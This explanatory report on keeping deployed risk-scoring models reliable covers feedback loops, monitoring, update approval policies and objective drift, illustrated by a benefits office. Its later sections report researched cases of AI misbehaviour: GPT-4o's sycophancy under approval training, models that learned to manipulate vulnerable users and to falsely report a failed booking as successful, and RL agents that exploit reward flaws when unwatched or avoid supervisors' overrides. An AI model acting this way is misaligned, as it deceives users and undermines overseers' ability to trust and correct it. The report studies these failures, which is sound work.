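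The swings can die out if the office responds gradually to the score. Suppose it makes more calls when the score is higher, so that the share of claims with errors is 30% minus half the score. Successive versions then score these claims at 30%, 15%, 22.5% and 18.75%, and settle at 20%. Liley and colleagues proved that scores converge if interventions and risks respond weakly enough to changes in the score, and otherwise can oscillate forever. They also showed that a better method of fitting the model can make its performance worse once people act on it. Even when scores converge, using them does not generally lead to the best use of limited staff.

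In their view, simple retraining treats errors caused by the intervention as if they came from changes in the world. Retraining is harmless if nobody acts on the score, but an agency that does act on it needs another method. It could record every intervention and model its effect, although this takes detailed data on what staff did and when. It could also keep the score fixed and adjust only the interventions. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, suggests removing outcomes that the model may have affected, but an office that phones every flagged claimant would have to exclude all its flagged claims.

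The most practical option that Liley and colleagues discuss is a hold-out set, a random group for whom staff do not use the score. If the example office did not call 500 of its 10,000 flagged claimants, about 150 of their claims would contain errors. The office could then estimate the risk without calls at 30%, with a standard error of two percentage points. The drawback is that calls would have prevented about 100 of those errors.

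### Retraining on the system's own errors

A wrong prediction can also cause the outcome it predicted. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If the model wrongly predicts death and doctors trust it, they may switch the patient to palliative care. The patient then dies, so the prediction looks correct in the record, and the next version of the model is trained on that record.

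The simulation used data on about 31,000 patients, and every false prediction of death was recorded as a death. In one experiment, the model started with a false positive rate of 20%, meaning it wrongly predicted death for a fifth of survivors. Adam and colleagues reset the threshold after each update to keep that rate at 20%, as measured on the recorded outcomes. But on separate, uncorrupted data, the rate rose steadily over 50 updates. The AUC hardly changed, because the model still ranked patients in much the same order.

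Another experiment followed the data year by year. A model trained on early patients and never updated did worse than one updated every year with correct records, but better than one updated with records that its own errors had corrupted. Updating on the latest year alone was among the worst methods, while keeping the original training data slowed the damage. The damage was also considerably smaller when doctors were sceptical of the model.

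*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) found that how people catch errors matters as well as how many they catch. A model deteriorated less when staff corrected a random half of its false positives than a model that made half as many false positives but had none corrected. The paper also warns that a silent trial, in which a model runs but staff do not see its output, cannot reveal this feedback loop. Most of the paper's simulations show the worst case because they assume that staff follow every prediction. For real-world evidence, it cites Malik's 2020 analysis of the property website Zillow, whose price estimates amplified errors in house prices.

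At the example office, mistakes by the tired reviewers raise the recorded share of errors among flagged claims from 30% to 37%. A score retrained on those records would overstate the risk. It could then put similar claims above the threshold and send more people with correct claims to the same reviewers.

This bias raises the apparent risk, while prevented errors lower it, so the two can offset each other. Suppose phone calls cut the real errors among flagged claims from 3,000 to 2,222, while reviewers wrongly find errors in one in ten of the 7,778 correct claims. The office would record 3,000 errors, the same as at launch, and no alarm based on that figure would go off.

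### A randomised test

Comparing flagged claims with unflagged ones cannot show whether a flag changes outcomes, because the two groups already differed in the features used to score them. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that removes this difference. It assigns each case one of two predictions at random, then compares the two groups' outcomes with a chi-squared test, a standard check for whether two proportions differ by more than chance. An agency can run this test before it trains or deploys a model.

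If a share α₀ of one group and α₁ of the other have the outcome, the number of cases needed in each group is

N = χ² · [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

where χ² is 3.841 for a test at the 5% level. For rates of 10% and 15%, the sum is 0.25 and the difference is 0.05, so

N = 3.841 × (0.50 − 0.0625) / 0.005 ≈ 336

The formula gives the number of cases at which a typical result only just reaches significance, so about half of tests that size would miss a real effect. Researchers usually plan for at least an 80% chance of finding the effect, which takes about twice as many cases.

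| Outcome rates | Cases per group from the formula | Cases per group for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 336 | about 690 |
| 10% and 11% | about 7,200 | about 14,750 |

The example office could use this method to test a reminder letter to flagged claimants. To detect a drop in errors from 15% to 10% of claims, the office would need about 1,380 claimants in total, or just over seven weeks of flagged claims. Detecting a drop from 11% to 10% would take almost three years. An effect that small can still matter, because one percentage point of a caseload of 100,000 is 1,000 people.

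Gower-Winter and Krempl tried their test on data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed items on its pages at random. The position of men's items affected how often people clicked on them, but the effect was so small that the test detected it only about half the time with samples of 100,000. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that if a test would need more cases than an organisation can afford or ethically use, it may be wrong to deploy a model in that setting unless another method can detect its effects.

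The test also assumes that outcomes arrive promptly and that the records are accurate. A null result does not prove there is no effect, because effects in different groups can cancel out. For example, a letter might help new claimants and confuse experienced ones, leaving the overall error rate unchanged.

### Choosing what to monitor

A one-off test does not show whether a score stays accurate in later years. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines how to monitor a model while staff are acting on it. Its example is a score for the risk that a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors book follow-up appointments for high-risk patients. These appointments prevent some readmissions, so the high-risk predictions look less accurate than they are.

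An agency therefore has to specify which risk it wants to monitor. The office in our example could monitor, for example, the share of flagged claims that would contain errors if nobody phoned, or the share that would contain errors after a call. The agency can then choose among three targets that Feng and colleagues compare.

| Target | What the office would check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Whether enough flagged claims have errors and enough unflagged claims are correct | Can hide a decline in one group |
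| Accuracy in each chosen group | The same, separately for groups such as disabled claimants | Needs more data at launch, and can miss a decline that does not match the chosen groups |
| No overconfident predictions | Whether the score is ever much more extreme than the true risk, for any kind of claimant | Harder to explain, and sensitive to small faults that existed at launch |

An agency can monitor each target using data from normal practice or from a randomised trial. If it uses data from normal practice, it must assume that it has recorded everything that influenced both staff decisions and outcomes, which it cannot check. The two accuracy targets also require that some people at every level of risk get each treatment. If staff follow the score closely, hardly any high-risk people go without help, so the agency has too few to compare with those who received it.

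Feng and colleagues simulated twelve kinds of decline. Monitoring that ignored the effect of doctors' decisions was erratic, raising the fastest alarms when the whole population changed and some of the slowest in other cases. Among the methods that adjusted for those decisions, checking for overconfident predictions was consistently the best at detecting a decline. Randomisation sped up detection only when the decline affected the treatment that doctors gave less often, because it produced more data on that treatment. It slowed detection when the decline affected the more common treatment.

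For their example, Feng and colleagues favour checking for overconfidence with data from normal operation, which avoids randomising. A benefits office could do the same for routine monitoring. But that method tests whether the predictions are right, so the office would still need a comparison group to learn whether the calls help anyone.

### What a government may randomise

The law differs between countries, but whether an agency may decide cases by lottery usually depends partly on how much choice the statute leaves it. If a statute entitles everyone who meets certain conditions to a benefit, officials cannot refuse some of them by lottery. A lottery also cannot replace a judgment that the law requires. Since 2022, Australian officials have had to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment for persistent failures, and a random cancellation would ignore those circumstances.

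Agencies usually have more freedom over whom to check. The American tax authority already selects some returns at random for audit, and Britain's DWP sends officials a random sample of low-risk requests for benefit advances. Reminder letters and phone calls are also good candidates for randomisation, provided nobody has a legal right to them. By contrast, the test in its pure form would sometimes show an official a high-risk score for a low-risk claim, and a decision based on that false score would be hard to defend in court. An agency can avoid this by randomising whether the official sees the score, which also tests directly whether the system improves decisions.

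One objection to randomisation is that it treats similar people differently. Adam and colleagues think that doctors would lose trust in a model that did this and that hospitals would not accept it. The objection is strong when the stakes are high, but weaker for a short phone call. A fixed threshold also treats nearly identical people differently, such as two claimants with scores of 0.199 and 0.201. An agency could randomise only the claims near the threshold, where it has the least reason to prefer one treatment, but it would then learn little about claims with much higher scores.

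Liley and colleagues raise the other main objection, which is that people in a hold-out set lose whatever benefit the system brings. At the example office, some of the 500 claimants who got no call would later owe money because of mistakes that a call would have caught. The office could check their claims as soon as it had recorded the outcome, correct any underpayments and write off any overpayments that arose during the test. If it cannot protect people like this, or if an error could cost someone their home, it should look for evidence that does not require withholding help.

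## How to approve updates without slow decline

When an alarm goes off, the agency has to find the cause before it chooses a response. Retraining the model is often the wrong response. If the employers' earnings file has not arrived, for instance, retraining would fit the example office's score to records that wrongly show thousands of employed people earning nothing. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists two other responses, investigating the alarm and repairing the data pipeline.

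### Choosing a response

| What the agency finds | Response | Case at the example office |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or faulty data | Repair the data and rescore the claims | The earnings file did not arrive |
| More claims above the threshold, with the same error rate | Add reviewers or move the threshold | A factory closure raises flags from 10,000 to 15,000 |
| Claims in the right order of risk, but with the wrong percentages | Recalibrate | A reminder letter halves errors among all kinds of claimant |
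| Claims in the wrong order of risk | Retrain | People with irregular earnings no longer make more errors than others |
| Errors with a cause that the data leave out | Change the inputs | A new question about rent confuses claimants |
| Drift that does no measurable harm | Leave the system alone | The high score band grows from 20% to 21% of claims |

Raising the threshold is quick, but it leaves more errors undetected. If the office raises it until only 10,000 of the 15,000 claims are flagged, and 20% of the other 5,000 contain errors, it will miss 1,000 errors that it could have found. The director should decide whether to accept that.

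Recalibration keeps the order of the scores and corrects the percentages. One simple method multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by a constant. If the error rate among claims that score 30% has fallen to 15%, the odds have fallen from 0.43 to 0.18, so the constant is 0.41. A claim that used to score 50% then scores 29%. The office has to estimate only this constant, and a few hundred reviewed claims may be enough to do so.

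Retraining needs far more data, and the agency's own decisions may have distorted the outcomes in those data. It also can't fix errors whose cause is missing from the inputs. The office could add rent to the score, after checking that using it is lawful and that it isn't a proxy for a protected characteristic, but it would do better to rewrite the confusing question.

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a rule for choosing between some of these responses, based on how far the inputs have shifted and whether the model shows signs of becoming less reliable. If only the inputs have shifted, the model stays as it is. If reliability has also fallen, the rule calls for recalibration when the model's percentages are wrong and retraining when it ranks cases in the wrong order. This avoids needless updates, but it would also miss concept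 drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. An agency should therefore treat a clear fall in accuracy as sufficient reason to act.

### Locked, scheduled and continuous updating

A locked model stays the same until someone approves a replacement. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, measured how much a locked model's predictions can worsen over time. A model that predicted deaths in an American hospital had an average loss of 0.08 at first and 0.10 ten years later. Another model predicted the star ratings of online reviews from their text. Its average error grew from 0.85 stars in 2008 to 1.15 in 2018.

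Continuous learning avoids this delay by changing the model as outcomes arrive, but nobody can properly test each version before it affects people. Two claimants with identical circumstances may also get different results in the same week. If either appeals, the agency must be able to reconstruct the version used for their claim.

Scheduled updates, perhaps once or twice a year, suit most benefits and tax offices better than weekly learning. These offices often wait months for reliable outcome data, so they would gain little from updating more often. They still need a faster route for urgent changes, such as a new statute. A schedule also doesn't determine what test an update must pass, and a test that looks reasonable can let a system decline for years.

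### How acceptable updates add up

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to let manufacturers update medical software under rules agreed in advance. The proposal did not specify what test an update should pass. One candidate is the "non-inferiority" test used in some drug trials, which requires only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one.

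Let mₖ(f) be the performance of version f on measure k, and let ε be the margin, the largest loss the agency will accept. A new version f′ is an acceptable replacement for f if

mₖ(f′) ≥ mₖ(f) − ε for every measure k, and mₖ(f′) > mₖ(f) for at least one

Without the margin, an update that found many more errors would fail because it was a tenth of a point worse on something else.

The study measured sensitivity and specificity. At the example office, sensitivity is the share of errors that the score flags, which was 60% at launch. Specificity is the share of correct claims that it does not flag, which was 92.6% at launch. In the scenario that Feng and colleagues designed, the margin is 5 points. Each update lowers one measure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, and the next update does the reverse. Both measures therefore fall by 1.25 points with every two updates, and by 12.5 points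 after 20 updates.

| Updates approved | Sensitivity | Specificity | Errors found | Correct claims reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 92.6% | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| 1 | 57.5% | 93.9% | 2,875 | about 5,810 |
| 2 | 58.8% | 91.4% | about 2,940 | about 8,190 |
| 10 | 53.8% | 86.4% | about 2,690 | about 12,940 |
| 20 | 47.5% | 80.1% | 2,375 | about 18,880 |

All 20 updates pass easily if the office compares each with the one before, because none loses more than half the margin. By the end, the score finds a fifth fewer errors than it did at the start and puts well over twice as many people with correct claims under review. Drug researchers call this decline "bio-creep".

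This decline can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Feng and colleagues mention manufacturers who simplify a model to make it cheaper or easier to explain, and developers who repeatedly fit a model too closely to its training data. Commercial motives can also contribute, since a supplier can market a version as "new and improved" when it is neither new nor improved.

The office would catch the decline after the fourth update, when only 23% of flagged claims contained errors, below its limit of 26%. But this works only because the office set the limit at launch. If it reset its limits with each new version, they would fall along with the score.

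### Six approval policies

Feng and colleagues simulated six policies. One approves every update and another approves none, so neither needs testing. Two use an ordinary test at the 5% level, one comparing each update with the latest approved version and the other comparing it with the first version. The remaining two, BAC and BABR, have a budget for mistakes.

BAC stands for "bad approval count". An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with at least one version approved earlier. In the simulations, the policy kept the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each test's risk of passing a bad version uses part of this budget of 0.2. An office that tested one version a month and spread the budget evenly could allow each test a risk of about 1.3%. At the usual 5%, 15 bad proposals could produce 0.75 bad approvals on average. Once a test falls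 outside the window, its share of the budget becomes available again. Otherwise, the budget would run out and even good updates would eventually fail.

A candidate must pass a comparison with each approved version, starting with the oldest, and testing stops at the first failure. The comparisons can share one error allowance because a bad version is approved only if it passes at least one comparison that it should fail.

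BABR, short for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", gives more room to a developer with a good record. It limits the estimated number of bad approvals as follows:

estimated bad approvals / (1 + new benchmarks) ≤ 0.2

A benchmark is an approved version that has proved at least as good as the previous benchmark on every measure and better on at least one, with no margin allowed. Two benchmarks within the window raise the budget from 0.2 to 0.6. The formula counts benchmarks instead of approvals because a developer could otherwise earn a larger budget by alternating between two nearly equal versions. A second limit covers versions that wrongly count as benchmarks.

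The table shows sensitivity in four simulations, each run 50 times. The first two columns show the final version's sensitivity, and the last two show the average over the whole run, which is higher when a policy approves good updates quickly.

| Policy | Updates steadily worse (final) | Updates better at first, then alternately worse and better (final) | Updates trained on growing data (average) | Large improvement every time (average) |
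|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | no better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Test against the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| Test against the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |

Testing against the latest version failed in the first simulation, where it approved almost nine updates on average and lost about seven points. Testing against the first version prevented that decline but did badly in the second simulation, where the first version was weak. Once the model had improved, the policy approved updates that undid much of the improvement. An agency therefore has to compare a candidate with its best earlier versions as well as with the first.

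The two budgeted policies avoided both failures. Feng and colleagues conclude that they did so without losing many good updates. That is fair if the alternative is another kind of test, but compared with approving everything, they lost almost ten points in the third simulation, although both ended at about 95%. Still, an agency can't know in advance that every update will be good, and if it approves everything and guesses wrong, it could end up with a useless model. Never updating was safe only when the available updates were bad.

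### When the population changes

The guarantees assume the population stays the same. Feng and colleagues tested what happens when it changes. If all versions got better and worse together and kept the same ranking, BAC still worked. If the ranking kept changing, BAC approved bad updates that happened to look good in testing. Its final version had a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the model that was never updated. The final figures exaggerate the difference because performance rose and fell in cycles, but BAC was still 2.5 points worse on average over the run.

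Feng and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the ranking is reasonably stable before relying on either policy. They also suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years and leave only the updates in between to an automatic rule.

In her 2020 paper, Feng tried to handle changing populations directly. Her method runs several approval policies side by side, from cautious to permissive, and gives more weight to those with lower past losses. After each round, it multiplies each policy's weight by exp(−λ × loss) and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. Suppose λ is 1.6, and two policies start with equal weights and have losses of 0.10 and 0.20 in every round. After ten rounds, the better policy has 83% of the weight.

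The method's main protection is that it can also decline to make a prediction, which incurs a fixed penalty. If the population changes by only a limited amount each round and the agency chooses suitable settings, the average loss stays below that penalty plus a margin. In four simulations with different patterns of change, a version that combined 12 policies did at least as well as the best of four single policies. It declined more often when population changes repeatedly made its predictions inaccurate, and less often when the population was stable.

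In a benefits office, declining to score a claim would mean sending it to staff, which would take their time and delay the decision. The guarantee covers only the average, so some groups could do much worse. It also requires knowing the correct outcomes for a random sample of cases in every round. The method can average the predictions of several versions, which makes it hard to tell a claimant what rule the office applied to her. A benefits office therefore has better reason to adopt the practice of sending some claims to staff unscored than to adopt the whole method.

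### Testing and releasing a new version

The office should keep the launch version and every version approved since in working order, so that it can run them all on the same recent claims. Recorded results alone aren't enough, since a new version may score better only because this year's claims are easier.

The test claims have to be ones that arrived after the developers finished training and that the developers have never seen. Each time developers see results on the same test set, they can adjust the next version to suit it, even without meaning to. The office's 5,000 stored claims are useful for spotting changed flags but become a less reliable test of accuracy each time the office reuses them. If the law changes, someone has to work out the right answers to the stored claims again.

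Next, the office runs both versions in parallel for three months. Both score all 25,000 claims, but only the old version affects decisions. Suppose each flags 2,500 claims, and 2,000 of these are flagged by both. Claims that both versions flag, or that neither flags, cannot affect the comparison. The office already reviews everything the old version flags, so the only extra reviews it needs are of the 500 claims that only the new version flags. Reviewers should not know which version flagged a claim.

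Suppose reviewers find errors in 150 of the 500 claims that only the old version flagged, and in 100 of the 500 that only the new one flagged. The new version finds 50 fewer of about 1,250 errors, a loss of 4 percentage points, and sends 50 more people with correct claims to review. The loss is within a 5-point margin, but the new version doesn't improve either measure, so the office should reject it.

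Parallel running cannot show how staff and claimants react to a new version, because neither group sees its output. For that, the office needs a staged release, which could mean using the new version for a random tenth of claims for a month. About 83 of these claims would be flagged, and about 25 of those should contain errors, give or take four. The office would notice a fall to 12 but could not tell a fall to 22 from chance. A staged release at this scale is therefore good for finding software faults, unclear notices and confused staff, but poor at detecting small losses of accuracy.

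A gradual rollout means that two versions are in use on the same day. That is easier to defend when the software only selects claims for checking. If it calculates payments, the office can't apply two readings of a statute to different people at once. It should run the new version in parallel with the old one, then switch everyone over on the same date.

The change log records what changed, why, who approved it, the test results and when it took effect. The office also stores the version number with every decision. Otherwise it could not tell which claimants a faulty version had affected.

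The last step is to test the rollback, which means returning to an earlier version or to manual work. An old version may no longer run if the claim form has changed, or be lawful if the statute has changed. The office should practise the rollback before each release, time it, and name the person who can order it.

### Change control plans for medical devices

The FDA now lets manufacturers of medical software agree on future changes with the agency in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan generally has three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second is a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the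 changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan when it reviews the device. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one, though other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The plan should also state when a change will happen and how many of the devices in use will receive it (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*). The FDA's guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that meets the law.

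A plan like this prevents slow decline only if its protocol requires the right comparison. If the protocol only requires each update to match the latest version within a margin, the FDA could approve a plan that leads to the losses in the first table from Feng and colleagues' scenario.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or changes its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after launch, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial. This is similar to an American change control plan, except that the provider of a benefits system normally carries out the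 assessment itself, and no agency like the FDA reviews it.

An agency that alters a system it bought can take on the provider's duties, which include risk management and detailed technical documentation. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists substantial modification as one way this can happen. A benefits agency that wanted to retrain a supplier's scoring model on its own claims would therefore first need to check whether the provider's assessment covered that retraining.

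It may not yet be clear whether an update counts as a substantial modification under the EU AI Act. The European Commission is still developing guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE. The Act's definition also applies to one change at a time and gives no method for adding up small ones. Separate draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk treat linked systems as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. This should make it harder to avoid the rules by moving a change into a separate tool.

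### Plans for benefits and tax systems

Any change to the weights of the example office's score currently needs approval. With a change control plan, the director could approve yearly retraining in advance, as long as it kept the same inputs and number of flags. A new input, a new use or a different threshold would still need separate approval.

The margin should be much smaller than in the medical study. At the example office, a 5-point drop in specificity would send 4,750 more people with correct claims through a review each year. The director could instead allow a drop of half a point, or 475 people, measured from the best earlier version so that small drops don't add up over successive updates. The three-month parallel run is large enough to measure a difference that small. The director should also set separate limits for disabled claimants.

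An update plan for medical software can usually treat the right answer as fixed, because a new law does not change whether a patient has had a stroke. But a new law can change whether a claimant is entitled to a payment, so an update plan for benefits software should stop applying to any decision the law affects until a lawyer has compared the software with the text of the law.

The hardest part is finding an independent body to approve the plan. The FDA is separate from the manufacturers it regulates, but a benefits agency would often approve its own plan. Caputo's proposal to require a new legal procedure for some updates would also depend on a way to measure how much an update changes. The example office's limit of 50 changed flags among 5,000 stored claims is a start, but an update that changed 40 flags would pass even if all 40 were on disabled people's claims, so the office should also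 count changes by group.

The yearly tax cycle suits scheduled updates, and the American IRS's random research audits could provide fresh test data, although the results take time. A tax authority could publish its plan and test results while keeping the score's weights secret. The plan should also state which measures an update must improve. If the authority counted only audits that found nothing, an update could pass while widening the racial disparity that Elzayn, Smith and colleagues found at the IRS.

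## How safeguards can change what the system optimises

An approval test only helps if the office measures the right thing. Safeguards make this harder because every limit or penalty gives a system's developers, suppliers and managers something new to aim at. Some safeguards also tighten automatically after a bad result, which can shift the aim a long way without any official choosing to do so. Objective drift is a change in what the system in effect optimises that nobody with authority decided on.

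### A penalty on complaints

Suppose software at the example office chooses the review policy with the highest R, the number of errors found in a year, as long as C, the number of complaints, stays within a limit c. A standard way to solve this kind of problem is to turn the limit into a penalty λ for each complaint above it. The software then maximises

R − λ(C − c)

The term λc is the same for every policy, so the software in effect maximises R − λC. The penalty works as an exchange rate, so if λ is 1.6, the software gives up 1.6 found errors to avoid one complaint.

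Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so adaptive software starts with a guess and raises it each time it breaches a limit. Suppose the office allows 200 complaints a year and the software can choose between policies A and B. Both review 10,000 claims, but B picks more people who seldom complain.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 3,000 | 2,600 |
| Correct claims reviewed | 7,000 | 7,400 |
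| Complaints | 400 | 150 |

Policy B finds 400 fewer errors and draws 250 fewer complaints, so the two policies tie when λ is 400 / 250 = 1.6. The software starts with λ at 1 and adds 0.25 after every quarter with more than 50 complaints.

| Quarter | λ | R − λC for policy A | R − λC for policy B | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2,600 | 2,450 | A |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2,500 | about 2,410 | A |
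| 3 | 1.50 | 2,400 | 2,375 | A |
| 4 | 1.75 | 2,300 | about 2,340 | B |

In the fourth quarter, complaints fall by 62.5% and the office meets its limit. But it now misses 400 more errors a year and reviews 400 more people whose claims are correct. Some of the people it has started to review may keep quiet because they don't know they can complain, or because they fear losing the benefit.

Many versions of this method also lower λ when complaints are under the limit. The software would then alternate between the policies. Policy A exceeds the limit by 200 complaints and policy B stays 50 below it, so λ holds steady only if the software uses B four times as often as A. Complaints would average exactly the limit of 200 a year, and a manager who saw only that figure would think the safeguard was working perfectly.

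The problem is that the office penalises complaints as a proxy for wrongful reviews. If it penalised wrongful reviews directly, policy A would score better than policy B at any penalty, because it finds more errors and wrongly reviews fewer people. Complaints looked like a reasonable substitute at launch, when there was one for every 17.5 wrongful reviews, but under policy B there is one for every 49. An analyst who still used the old ratio would estimate about 2,600 wrongful reviews from 150 complaints, when there are 7,400.

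Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. In the example, the penalty favours the policies under which complaints are a poor measure of wrongful reviews.

A penalty on a proxy can still do good if the system has a good way to respond to it. Suppose that under a policy C, staff phone people before opening a review and drop the reviews that prove unnecessary. This policy finds 2,950 errors, wrongly reviews 6,000 people and draws 200 complaints. C would score highest for any λ between 0.25 and 7, and B would score highest above that. But software that only selects claims cannot make phone calls, so it can respond to the penalty only by selecting different people.

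The office's real score keeps its weights until someone approves a change, so a penalty cannot alter it immediately, but people can make the same change more slowly. A supplier that is paid for each error found and charged for each complaint faces the same trade-off every time it retrains the score, as does a manager whose bonus depends on both figures.

### When approval becomes the training target

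Agencies often hope to improve a system by training it on staff corrections, but the system then learns to predict what reviewers will uphold, even when the reviewers are wrong. Ratings cause a similar problem. If officials rate a language model's case summaries, a busy official may prefer a summary that lets her close the file quickly.

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the commercial models behind ChatGPT, shows how fast this can happen. OpenAI trains these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

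OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had enough evidence to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Adding a new signal can have this effect even if the old one is unchanged, because the old one then makes up less of the total score. OpenAI has not said what weights it used, so the numbers here are invented. A truthful answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 10% and the primary signal 90%, the truthful answer scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.72. The two tie when approval's weight is 20%, and at 30% the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.71.

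OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of data it had just added to the training. A model trained to get thumbs-up clicks would probably do well in such a trial whether or not its answers had improved. A few expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it.

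This account is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it does not isolate the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

According to a later theoretical paper, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training on approval increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are more common among a model's high-scoring answers than among its answers in general. Suppose 30% of a model's draft summaries wrongly agree with the official's first impression, but 45% of the top-rated drafts do. Training towards the top-rated drafts would then increase wrongful agreement. If only 20% of the top-rated drafts wrongly agreed, the same training would reduce it. An agency could make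 this comparison on a few hundred drafts before training the model.

Average results can hide the damage if a model behaves badly with only a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on feedback from simulated users. In one experiment, the model advised people who were tempted by things like drugs or violence. Only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged them, while it gave the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

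Another of their experiments is closer to the work of a benefits office. The model tried to book tickets for users, but the booking tool returned an error, and users who heard about the error tended to give bad feedback. Users could not see the tool, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lies stopped, but the first model learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Conventional safety data was not very effective either, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

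None of these users was real, and the researchers concede that some of their scenarios are unrealistic. The experiments show that a filter can redirect bad behaviour instead of ending it, but not how often this happens in practice.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters in chats with real users on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted people to chat more but could not train the model on that directly, so it used the scores of a reward model, trained mainly on paid annotators' preferences, as a proxy. In tests on conversations from the public, the reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But when Meta released version 12, the company's measure of how deeply people engaged fell by 2.9%.

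A second reward model, which Meta had trained on conversations from internal testing, preferred version 12 only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two models' preference rates as a warning, and try to keep the preference rate below 65%. The next three versions did better. One failure among eight public releases is weak evidence for setting the limit at exactly 65%, but it shows that a suspiciously good score can be a reason to stop. Even engagement, Meta's real target, is a poor measure of whether a chat was good for the user.

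### Learning from overrides

An override can change a system's objective even if nobody uses it as a rating. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. If a supervisor sometimes replaces its action, the system may learn to behave well, or it may learn to avoid the supervisor. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) works out which behaviour to expect from four common learning rules.

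Three of the rules estimate Q(s, a), the total reward that the system can expect if it takes action a in situation s:

Q(s, a) = immediate reward + γ × value of the next step

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The rules differ in how they value the next step. Q-learning assumes the system will take the best available action. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the system itself would choose, while empirical Sarsa uses the action actually taken, including any override. The fourth rule, an evolution strategy, tries out whole policies and keeps those that get the most reward, without estimating the value of the next step.

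Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa eventually learn the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. When a supervisor replaces an action, these rules attribute the result to the replacement, so the estimated value of the original action doesn't change. The other two rules take overrides into account.

A small experiment shows the difference most clearly. A system chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and in either place it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task honestly earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns one point more in either place. If the system chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the system loses 3 points.

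| Learning rule | Chosen task | Behaviour in the simulation | Behaviour in reality | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits the flaw | Would exploit the flaw | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Works honestly | Exploits the flaw | 3 |

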